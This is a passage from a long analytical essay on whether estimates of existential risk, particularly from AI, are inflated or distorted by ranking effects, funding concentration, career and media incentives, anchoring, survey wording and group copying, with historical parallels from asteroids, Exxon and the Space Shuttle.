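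Which row is right depends on the errors, which nobody can observe. titotal inferred them from how much people disagree. Most of the AI experts in the XPT put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 between one in a thousand and near certainty, which suggests a smaller spread than on the five-year question. Averaging many people's estimates would reduce the errors further, as dan.pandori points out, provided the forecasters aren't copying one another.

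There are good reasons to expect large errors in these estimates. People guessing Tanzania's population know it is more than ten thousand and less than a billion, but the probability of a rare disaster has no such lower limit. Estimators also often multiply several uncertain factors together, and the errors in each can compound.

The simulation assumes unbiased errors, but multiplying probabilities can also push estimates down. Carlsmith suspects that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that each added premise lowers the final estimate. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance at each of several stages.

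"Leaning neither way" can mean two things. titotal's errors lean neither way in the sense that they are as likely to be 100 times too high as 100 times too low. The ordinary average of such estimates is still thousands of times the truth, even for a threat picked at random, because the huge overestimates dominate it. Smith and Winkler's theorem uses a stricter sense, in which the ordinary average is right. An estimator who was unbiased in that sense would typically have to guess far too low, and ranking her threats would then do much less harm.

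The simulation also assumes that the errors on different threats are independent. Smith and Winkler illustrate why this matters with two equally good options that an analyst is equally likely to rate too high or too low. If the errors are independent, at least one option looks too good 75% of the time. If the errors always match, that falls to 50%, and the estimate for the chosen option is right on average.

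A forecaster's errors probably match to some extent across hazards, since some XPT participants were pessimistic across hazards. The economist Matt Clancy notes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) that this was true even of hazards that seem unrelated. General pessimism of this kind raises every estimate without changing the order. It is a bias, and perhaps a big one, but ranking the hazards doesn't make it worse.

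### Has anyone already corrected for this?

The simulated researcher takes her top estimate at face value, but real researchers need not. Smith and Winkler recommend mixing the estimate with a prior guess about options of that type. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal works through the formula, which gives the estimate a weight of 1/(1 + (e/t)²), where e is the spread of the errors and t is the spread of the true values. The weight is 0.8 if the errors are half as spread out as the true values, and 0.2 if they are twice as spread out. In the simulated world of threats it would be about 0.05, so even a very high estimate would barely change the prior guess.

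The charity evaluator GiveWell does something like this by hand. It multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming children by 0.13, because the evidence comes largely from follow-ups to one experiment. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* argues that such sceptical adjustments mostly deal with the optimizer's curse, but concedes that GiveWell doesn't make them consistently. titotal looked for similar adjustments among existential risk estimators and found none. The estimators could easily have known about the curse, since LessWrong carried a post called *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. But they may discount privately, and nobody could tell from a published 5% whether its author had first thought of 20%.

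It is harder to say where the prior should come from, a question Ben-Haim puts to his students. GiveWell can look at hundreds of other charities, but there is no comparable record of extinction hazards. Jim Buhler, another of the forum users, doubted that experience with ordinary charities is any guide to them. Pulling every estimate towards the average can also overcorrect. *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that it makes the winner's estimate too low when one option is far better than the rest. People who worry about AI think it is such an exception, and the formula can't be used to determine whether they are right.

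Jack_S also objected that several people identified AI as a danger without ranking it against other risks, often long before they gave it a number, and that evidence has accumulated since. titotal replied that people are asked for their p(doom), and not their probability of a supervolcano, because someone else has already ranked AI near the top. That seems a fair reply when the estimate comes from a newspaper interview, but a much weaker one when it comes from someone who started from how the technology works.

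A simulation like titotal's can show that ranking might inflate an estimate ten-thousandfold without anyone being careless, but not that this has happened to any particular estimate. Inflation that large is impossible for some estimates because probabilities can't exceed 100%. For example, nobody can overestimate a true 1% risk by more than a factor of 100.

Cutting a 1% estimate to one in a million because of titotal's model would also repeat a mistake that *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes. When an argument yields a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is flawed may be far larger than that probability. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the model is right about a threat and gives the remaining 10% to the original estimate of 1%. Her overall probability should be about 0.1%, which is a tenth of the original estimate and a thousand times the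 model's.

titotal suggests a way to find out how large the errors are, which is to have a research group rank risks whose true probabilities are already known, and then see how far off its top one is. titotal had neither the time nor the money to try it and invited others to.

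## Do funding, careers and media attention reward high estimates?

titotal's simulated researcher makes honest mistakes. Real researchers also have donors, employers and journalists to think about, and if those people prefer large numbers, the mistakes will lean upwards. It's easy to find someone who gains from a large number. Showing that the gain moved an estimate takes a comparison, for example between what the same people said before and after they got a grant, or between what they say in public and what they write on an anonymous form.

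Medicine offers a partial parallel. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled studies of drug and device trials and found that manufacturer-funded trials reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other trials. But a manufacturer wants to sell its product, and it isn't obvious that a philanthropist wants to hear that a catastrophe is likely. Some might be relieved to hear that it isn't. Others may prefer high estimates because they have argued for years that the risk is high and have hired staff who agree.

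### One very large donor

Funding for AI risk is highly concentrated. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving first, with $409 million in 2025, and the philanthropic adviser Longview second, with $60 million. Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 70% of the list's 2025 total of about $566 million, though the figures are best guesses and some money is counted twice because one fund passes it to another. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

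The bulletin forecasts that the share will fall to a little over half in 2026, partly because the OpenAI Foundation plans to start giving. But the donors are more connected than the list of names suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million in its main 2026 round. The version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* on LessWrong adds that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have been in the field for a long time, and that people who have recently started worrying about AI haven't yet brought much money. So the donors have probably gone through the same selection as the people who produce the estimates.

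In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures account for a "concentrated share" of the philanthropy in this area, and it invites other donors to correct its blind spots. It adds that many of its top grantees want less than half of their income to come from any single source. According to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which include malaria and farm animals, and over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures.

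Researchers who study hazards other than AI have far less funding to apply for. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* shows 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million going to AI and 7% to biology. Founders Pledge, one of the larger funders of unofficial diplomacy on nuclear stability, took in $10.8 million for its whole catastrophic risk programme in 2025. This gap gives young scientists who could work on either nuclear war or AI a financial reason to choose AI.

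The difference doesn't show whether funding influences estimates, though, because donors who think AI is the largest risk would give it the most money even if no researcher ever adjusted a number to please them. It is at least as plausible that estimates influence funding as the reverse.

### Twenty-eight drafts

Among critics, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have pressed this point hardest. When they wrote *Democratising Risk*, Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy, and Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had helped to found. By their count, Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for global catastrophic risks in general by December 2021. They also point out that rich donors often hold advisory positions in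 the field.

They object to the outlook they think this money sustains, which they call the techno-utopian approach. Its adherents believe that a technologically advanced future could hold an enormous number of happy beings, perhaps no longer quite human. In their view, failing to reach that future would be an existential catastrophe, and preventing that failure comes before nearly everything else.

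Cremer and Kemp describe how a moral outlook could affect someone's probability estimates, although it needn't. Researchers who care above all about extinction look for a single hazard that could kill everybody directly. AI qualifies because nobody can yet rule out the various ways in which it might do that. Climate change would do most of its damage through other things going wrong at the same time, so researchers who ask whether it could kill everyone by itself tend to answer no, although they have much more data about it. The resulting ranking of risks reflects what researchers can imagine. Toby Ord ranked AI first, but he calls the case for it the most speculative of those for major risks in his book.

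This would push the AI estimates up and the climate estimates down, rather than inflate all estimates. Cremer and Kemp don't test this, since they don't compare the estimates of researchers with and without Open Philanthropy's money. The pattern they describe would also appear if AI were the greater danger. Bostrom published the core of the outlook in 2002 and 2003, years before Open Philanthropy existed, so the money can't have created it, though it may well have kept it dominant.

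Cremer and Kemp's experience of publishing the paper is the more worrying evidence. In an accompanying post, they say that it went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that they lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over it. They say some senior scholars tried to stop it, largely for fear that it would offend donors and cut off funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort and supplies many of the field's staff and donors. Others thanked them privately for the paper but asked not to be named.

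Cremer and Kemp also say they don't know whether the fear was warranted. Several grantmakers replied under the post that it wasn't. One offered to fund in-depth criticism, another wrote that he wouldn't hold the paper against Cremer and Kemp in any decision, and a third said that whoever had mentioned angry funders wasn't speaking for Open Philanthropy. Some readers thought the paper had met resistance because it tried to argue too many things at once and gave little support for several of them.

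I don't see how anyone outside could settle that.

 

The grantmakers' assurances may have been sincere, but they could still have had little effect, because the person who decides whether a critical paper is released is often a nervous colleague two levels below the donor, guessing what the donor would object to. But these colleagues feared criticism of a moral outlook and of the people associated with it, and nobody in the account told the authors to raise or lower an estimate.

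### Prizes for changing the donor's mind

Some donors have offered money for arguments against their own estimates. In September 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its view of AI or informed a panel of superforecasters. It published its positions and how far an argument would have to move them. For example, it estimated a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control if AI of roughly human ability arrives by 2070. The table in its announcement set thresholds of 7% and 35%, so an argument for either a lower or a higher estimate could win. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and it became very unlikely that anyone would be paid.

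Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor in 2023, with $225,000 for six essays. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists the winners, chosen from 135 entries. At least five of the six argued that an AI catastrophe was less likely, or advanced AI further off, than people worried about AI believed. One was titled *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. The judges didn't endorse everything in the essays. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the XPT, in which superforecasters gave low estimates of risk, and called the results the best recent challenge to its view of AI.

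The institute's later income is better evidence than the prizes. Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the XPT specifically, but in December 2022, two months after the forecasting ended, it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's further work. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* describes this work as meant to improve policy and reduce existential risk. The low estimates came out in 2023. In February 2025 the institute got $10.1 million for another three years, partly for research on existential risk forecasts, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025). A further $1.07 million went to a panel of AI experts, which matches the description of the institute's repeated survey, LEAP. The institute's main grant therefore grew by 60% after it published low estimates, which is evidence against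 the idea that such estimates lose an organisation its funding.

A single worried donor pays for much of the research that compares people who are worried about existential risk with people who aren't, and can influence which questions get asked without changing the answers. The prizes totalled only $300,000, less than a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving spent on the subject in 2025, and a third prize of $25,000 would not support a sceptic for long.

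### Can a sceptic keep the job?

An institute that exists to prevent a catastrophe has little to offer a researcher who puts the chance of that catastrophe at 1 in 10 million, and she will find it hard to write her next grant application. If she decides on 1% instead of 10%, hardly anything changes, because the expected deaths still justify her work. Career incentives should therefore strongly discourage very low estimates but give researchers little reason to move from 5% to 20%.

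The careers of known sceptics roughly fit this pattern. Ben Garfinkel, despite his low estimate for AI, became director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The philosopher David Thorstad began a long series of blog posts called *Exaggerating the risks* while he was a fellow of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which drew on the same donors. He then moved to an ordinary philosophy department, at Vanderbilt. These are only two people, chosen because they are well known, and sceptics who quietly left the field after a year would be harder to find.

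Donors also don't agree on one estimate that an employee could aim for. In an informal 2021 survey, four Open Philanthropy staff members put the chance that misdirected AI would drastically reduce the value of the future at 6%, 35%, 50% and 50%.

Another complaint is that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute employs people to explain why AI is dangerous, while no equivalent organisation employs people to explain why it isn't. Over time this should produce more, and better polished, arguments for high estimates. The institute's staff reply that it was founded to speed AI up, and that its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, became frightened a few years later. According to one staff member, its first big donor, Peter Thiel, liked its enthusiasm for technology and stopped giving when it grew too gloomy, so in that case a higher estimate lost the institute funding.

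The imbalance is also smaller than it looks, because people who think the risk is low rarely need a dedicated institute to support their work. Arvind Narayanan, for example, is a professor at Princeton and wrote a successful book, *AI Snake Oil*, with Sayash Kapoor. Universities employ many people who think the danger is remote, but most of them never write about it because a paper arguing that something won't happen is hard to publish in a good journal. Their silence makes it look as if they have no arguments.

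The incentive to give high estimates is weaker for hazards that a public agency monitors. A volcanologist at a geological survey earns the same salary whether or not a volcano shows signs of erupting. It would help to fund existential risk estimates the same way.

### What journalists want

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed tests in which the website Upworthy showed visitors different headlines for the same story. Across about 105,000 headlines and 5.7 million clicks, each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, from about 15 clicks per thousand views to a little over 15.3. Because Upworthy assigned the headlines at random, the words must have caused the difference.

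In this study, sad words raised clicks and fearful words slightly lowered them, though people often cite it as proof that predictions of doom attract readers. Upworthy specialised in uplifting stories, which may explain the result. Its headlines also contained no probabilities of extinction, and the study measured what readers click on, not what experts say. It is better evidence that editors will pick the gloomier of two available estimates than that anyone makes a gloomier estimate to get picked.

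Media coverage can also make an estimate sound worse than the estimator intended. Cremer and Kemp note that the media repeatedly report Ord's one in six as the chance of human extinction, although he meant the broader category of existential catastrophe.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later became chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. The experts the media sought out most were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock connected this with a style of thinking. Experts who explained everything through one big idea gave confident forecasts, which appeal to interviewers, but they were often wrong.

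Fame might make experts overconfident, or journalists might prefer experts who already were. Either way, the public hears about existential risk from the people with the most extreme estimates, low as well as high. Yann LeCun's near-zero estimate for AI has had at least as much airtime as anybody's 5%. (AI companies, which critics accuse of profiting from warnings about their own products, are interviewed too.) Tetlock's result therefore implies that famous experts' estimates will be too extreme in both directions, rather than consistently too high.

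Publicity can also hurt scientists who raise an alarm. In March 1998 an astronomer announced that an asteroid called 1997 XF11 would pass very close to the Earth in 2028 and that a collision was possible. The announcement made front pages around the world. Within about a day, colleagues found old photographs of the asteroid, recalculated its orbit and ruled out an impact. The embarrassed astronomers set up a system for checking one another's calculations before announcing anything, and the next year they adopted a ten-point scale, partly to keep such reports in proportion.

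### Asteroids after the Cold War

Asteroids are also the best place to look for a distorted estimate, because some people had an obvious motive to exaggerate the risk and others later counted the asteroids. In January 1992, a few weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved, weapons scientists met at the Los Alamos laboratory to discuss how to intercept an asteroid. Congress had asked NASA to study the question. Many of the participants had worked on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. They included Edward Teller, the physicist who had done most to promote both that plan and the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet threat they had worked to counter was gone, and intercepting asteroids called for similar equipment.

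In *Colliding Worlds* (2007), Felicity Mellor argues that a small group of astronomers had been promoting the idea that an asteroid impact could destroy civilisation. Many of them disliked the idea of weapons in space, yet they kept meeting missile defence scientists. Mellor attributes this to the story they told about asteroids, in which technology saves the world and a weapon is therefore needed. Some astronomers resisted, including Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro, who warned in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

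Mellor documents the motive and the alliance in detail. Her subject is the stories, however, and not whether the probabilities were right.

NASA's 1992 report on searching for asteroids estimated that about 2,100 near-Earth asteroids were more than a kilometre across, the size at which an impact might threaten civilisation, give or take a factor of two. In 2011 a NASA team using an infrared space telescope estimated that there were about 980, of which astronomers had already found 911. The early estimate was therefore too high by about a factor of two, near the edge of its margin of error. An incentive to give high estimates would predict an error in that direction, but astronomers in 1992 were also extrapolating from a small number of discoveries, and such estimates can be off by a factor of two without any incentive to inflate them.

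The much larger fall came from finding the asteroids. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance that an asteroid of one to ten kilometres hits the Earth at 1 in 6,000 for an average century and 1 in 120,000 for the next hundred years, because astronomers know where nearly all of them are going. The people who had warned about asteroids did much of this work. A survey telescope succeeds when it finds an asteroid and shows that it will miss, so its operators lost nothing when the danger shrank.

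NASA's spending on its near-Earth object programme rose from about $4 million in 2009, when astronomers had already found most of the large asteroids, to about $40 million in 2014. By then Congress had asked NASA to look for much smaller asteroids, and the White House wanted to send astronauts to one.

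## How much do estimators copy one another?

Even estimators who face no pressure from funders have read other people's estimates, and they probably know some of the people who made them. Seeing a number can shift a person's own estimate, an effect called anchoring. In the classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Anchoring is presumably stronger for estimates of human extinction, because estimators have less to go on than people who could start by naming African countries.

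### 5% or 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute got a far bigger effect from the college graduates whose median for human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. It had recruited them through the survey platform Prolific, mostly from Britain and the United States. When asked for percentages, they also gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both the 5% and the 2% were between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalls first wondering whether he could have skipped the forecasters and asked random people on the internet.

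Before the institute asked the same pool for odds, it showed them ten events of known probability, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was now 1 in 30 million.

That is a 600,000-fold drop, close to the drop for extinction as a whole. In both versions the AI figure was about half of the total, so the respondents seem to have had a fairly steady idea of AI's share of the risk but hardly any idea of how large the risk was.

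The institute had changed both the format and the examples, and either could have caused the difference. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%". Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may therefore be content to write 1%, yet feel that 1 in 100 sounds alarming and choose a much larger denominator. When the institute later reran the survey without the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest one left. Karger isn't sure whether they are badly calibrated or just trying to say that the risk is tiny. The institute could separate the effects of format and examples by asking for percentages after showing rare events, and for odds after showing common ones.

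The test also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth, and neither holds up well when checked. If the chance of extinction stayed at 1 in 15 million for every 78 years, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, whereas a typical mammal species lasts about a million. Humans are more widespread than a typical mammal and can see asteroids coming, but they also have nuclear weapons.

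The public's other answers make the 5% look less reasonable. Bridget Williams, in a post written with the institute, gives the respondents' median year for human extinction as 2500 and their median for the number of people still to be born as 9 billion. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, 9 billion births would take about 70 years. Most respondents probably never compared the two answers.

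Still, the question about the year is useful as a third format, because it involves neither percentages nor odds. If people meant that extinction was as likely before 2500 as after it, and the danger is the same every year, the chance by 2100 comes to about 11%. That's close to 5% and nowhere near 1 in 15 million. (A question about the year of extinction does invite people to picture it happening, which is a nudge of its own.)

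Someone who gives a percentage may also take it less seriously than the person who records it. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a New York Times podcast host asked her for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and then, as Karger remembers it, answered about 15%.

At the time of that interview, the institute hadn't tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters, so it couldn't say how far the experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1% would have fallen. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee guessed that they would have fallen less than the public's estimates. Most experts arrived with a considered view, and superforecasters are used to converting between formats. The guess is probably right, but a commenter replied that it would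 still allow a thousandfold drop for superforecasters and a ten-thousandfold drop for experts. The superforecasters' estimate would then be 1 in 100,000 and the experts' about 1 in 170,000, so the experts would be the less worried group.

Even experts' forecasts can depend on how a question is worded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey that asked AI researchers when events would happen in two logically equivalent ways. One version asked for the year by which an event would have, say, a 50% chance of having happened. The other gave a number of years and asked for the chance that the event would happen within that time. The two versions produced different forecasts on every prediction question, and the organisers averaged them.

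Researchers can find out which format works better by testing them on risks with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings. Karger said in 2024 that his collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading such an experiment. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some formats were already producing more accurate answers than others, though Karger didn't know whether that would hold up.

### The numbers everyone has read

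Estimators can anchor on *The Precipice*, which is widely read in the field and puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Toby Ord warns that each figure in his table could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the total anywhere from 1 in 18 to 1 in 2. People often cite the one in six without this warning.

The respondents at the 2008 Oxford conference who gave the 19% estimate also estimated the risk from separate hazards. They gave 5% each to superintelligent AI and to weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). Few people now rank nanotechnology weapons as a joint top threat, but people kept citing the 19% total that included them.

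The XPT's organisers gave participants anchors. Their background notes on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%. Those matching figures may overstate agreement, because people also tend to write 5% when they mean "small, but don't ignore it". Some participants openly relied on published figures. Karger describes an expert who based forecasts on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one random philosopher's beliefs and not evidence of any kind. They did not resolve the disagreement.

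The list can't explain everything, because the superforecasters had it too, and their final estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with the AI experts' 3%. Perhaps the superforecasters are better at resisting anchors. They may also have noticed that many of the forecasts came from people who knew one another.

Anchoring can also lower estimates. One participant, who put extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% for AI and a similar figure from Joe Carlsmith as the most pessimistic estimates a sane person could give, and had therefore given lower ones.

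titotal sketches how this might go for a new hazard. A prominent thinker gives 5% in a report on mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. A few others read it and, when somebody asks them, stay near 5%. Everyone else sees that the clever people are all around 5% and adopts it as the moderate position. If the first thinker had happened to say 0.1%, then that would now be the moderate position. It's an imagined case, and titotal doesn't trace a real estimate through these stages.

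### A survey from someone with known views

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was openly pessimistic, sent a two-question survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI safety. Forty-four replied. One question was how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean was 40%.

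Another survey of the field in the same period received 75 replies, with a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 23% for existential catastrophe from AI. Its question also covered deliberate misuse, so its estimates should have been the higher of the two surveys'.

People who argued about this gap online offered several explanations. Bensinger himself suggested that respondents might have leaned toward his view, because they knew what he thought and where he worked, and some had followed a forum discussion that led to the survey.

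Part of the gap must come from who replied. In Bensinger's survey, five of the 27 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, and their median estimate was 70%. The other survey had one MIRI respondent out of 43. But even without the MIRI staff and everyone who left the employer blank, the median in Bensinger's survey was 26%.

The answer formats also differed. Bensinger had respondents fill in a blank, while the other survey offered a list of options that started at 0.0001%, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. A list like that makes low answers look normal.

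Some respondents also worried about looking odd. One researcher recalled feeling uneasy about entering 65% in an earlier survey, which he thought was anonymous, because he expected respected colleagues to put 10%. He entered it anyway. It is not known how many others adjusted their estimates.

Bensinger could have measured the effect of his name by sending half of the invitations under someone else's name, though with 44 replies he wouldn't have learned much.

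### How a group comes to agree

Economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch (1992) modeled how sensible people can copy one another into a mistake through what they called an information cascade. Suppose a hazard is either serious or not, and each researcher has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way two times in three. The researchers announce their verdicts in turn, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them.

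The first researcher follows her own evidence. The second follows his, since at worst it cancels out hers. If both say "serious", the third should say so too, even if her own evidence points the other way, because their two pieces of evidence outweigh her one. The fourth learns nothing from the third, who would have said "serious" either way, so he is in the same position, as is everyone after him. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third follows her own, as the first did.

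So the first pair to agree determines the whole group's conclusion. Both are wrong with probability 1/9 and right with probability 4/9, so the group ends up wrong one time in five. If a hundred researchers had pooled their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

The cascade model applies only partly to probability estimates, because they convey more information than yes-or-no verdicts. A researcher who says 3% when everybody else says 5% reveals some of her evidence, and the others can use it. The model better describes how people decide whether a hazard deserves attention or whether to work on it.

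In a laboratory experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy, and paid them for accuracy. Each student answered every question five times, and some saw the other students' answers between rounds. Those students' answers converged and they grew more confident, but their average got no more accurate. Simon Farrell pointed out in a reply that the typical individual did get closer to the truth, because the most extreme guesses moved toward the others.

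Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found that a group's average estimate became more accurate when everyone had equal influence. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate. Existential risk research has a few such central people, including Ord.

Discussion can also make a group's views more extreme than the average of what its members thought beforehand. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together small groups in liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs to discuss climate change and two other political issues. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in their anonymous answers. Psychologists call this group polarisation, and it suggests that people at an institute full of worried colleagues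 will become more worried as they discuss the risks together.

In the XPT, where teams contained both kinds of forecaster, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in their first private forecasts to 3% at the end, though Karger doesn't put much weight on the change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later study of people who disagreed strongly. One side put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Neither side moved much, although Karger estimates that they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Hearing opponents' arguments evidently isn't enough to make people copy their estimates. Neither study looked at whether people who already agree copy one another.

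A group can converge without anyone changing their mind. Suppose nine colleagues give estimates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 30%. The median is 5%. If the three with the lowest estimates decide the work is pointless and leave, the median becomes 10%, and a newcomer will think 10% is the normal view. Even the XPT, which lasted a few months, had this problem, with 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropping out.

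### What are a hundred opinions worth?

Statisticians can put a number on the cost of copying. Suppose that n people estimate the same thing, that each one's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of their average is then (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). If m people made independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

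m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between respondents' errors is 0.2, 100 people are equivalent to about 5 independent opinions. If it is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 2. Adding more people barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.2, the 13 respondents from the 2008 conference are equivalent to nearly 4 independent opinions, and the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the 2023 question on extinction are equivalent to about 5.

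This makes averaging less likely to cancel out errors like those in titotal's simulation. If each person's error has a standard deviation of two powers of ten, averaging the exponents of 100 independent estimates leaves a typical error of a factor of 1.6. If the errors are correlated at r = 0.2, the factor is about 8, and at r = 0.5 it is about 26.

Nobody knows r, the correlation between estimators' errors, for extinction estimates, and it can't be measured with a survey on a single question. An error that everybody shares shifts all the answers equally, so if each estimator's error has variance σ², the variance among the answers is on average only σ²(1 − r). A tight cluster can therefore mean that people are accurate or that they have copied one another.

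Researchers can check whether forecasters made the same errors on questions that have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on the XPT's short-range questions, taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation, so their errors must have partly cancelled. This is encouraging about the participants, but it may not carry over to their extinction forecasts, because they knew different things about the near future but were all guessing at the same few unknowns about extinction.

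### Agreeing for good reasons

Estimators can agree without copying one another. Astronomers all give much the same chance of a large asteroid impact because they use the same catalogue of orbits. Their errors are almost perfectly correlated, so the effective number of independent estimates is close to 1, but this hardly matters because the errors are small.

Copying can also be sensible. In titotal's example, a man who gave Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption was wrong by a factor of about 700, and he would have done much better if he had copied a volcanologist's estimate.

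Copying does harm when somebody counts the copies as separate estimates. If a biosecurity researcher gives 10% for AI because Ord does, her belief may be perfectly reasonable, but a survey that includes them both has counted Ord twice. The survey needs what Aird and other effective altruists call an "independent impression", meaning what a person would think if she gave no weight to other people's conclusions. This is hard to report accurately, because someone who has known for ten years that Ord says one in ten can't easily work out what she would have thought otherwise.

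Estimators disagree widely, which is the best evidence against wholesale copying. Ben Garfinkel put the risk from AI this century at 1% or less, and Eliezer Yudkowsky puts his own p(doom) above 95%. They could still share an error, though, and smaller groups of them may copy one another. In Bensinger's survey, the median estimate was 70% at MIRI and 26% at OpenAI. Colleagues may have persuaded one another, or they may have picked employers who already agreed with them. Either way, the overall median depended a good deal on how many people from each organisation replied.

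## Which way do the interests of companies, laboratories and governments push?

The OpenAI staff who answered Bensinger's survey in 2021 gave a median estimate of 26% for existential risk from AI, the technology they were helping to build. This is unusual, because people who run a dangerous activity mostly give low estimates of its danger. They have an incentive to do so, since a high figure in an internal memo can become evidence in a lawsuit, lead to budget cuts, or hurt colleagues who have spent twenty years on the work. If the work is secret, nobody outside can point out mistakes. The staff are also a selected group, because people who thought the activity reckless either never applied or left.

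An oil company's private estimates can differ greatly from what it tells the public. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) compared the global warming projections that Exxon's own scientists had made since the 1970s with later temperatures. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the scoring method. For much of that time, Exxon told the public that the science was too uncertain to act on. Commercial pressure affected the company's public statements rather than its scientists' projections.

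Governments also play down hazards of their own making. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat until 1992, so for 13 years anyone counting laboratory accidents had reason to leave out one of the worst. Governments have the opposite incentive when the weapons belong to another country. In the late 1950s the US Air Force, which wanted money for missiles, expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, but in 1961 it had four. It helps to know whether the organisation behind an official estimate is responsible for the hazard or receives money to counter it.

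### One in 100, or one in 100,000

The Space Shuttle is the clearest case, because two groups of insiders estimated its risk and NASA then flew it often enough to check their estimates. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and the managers the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

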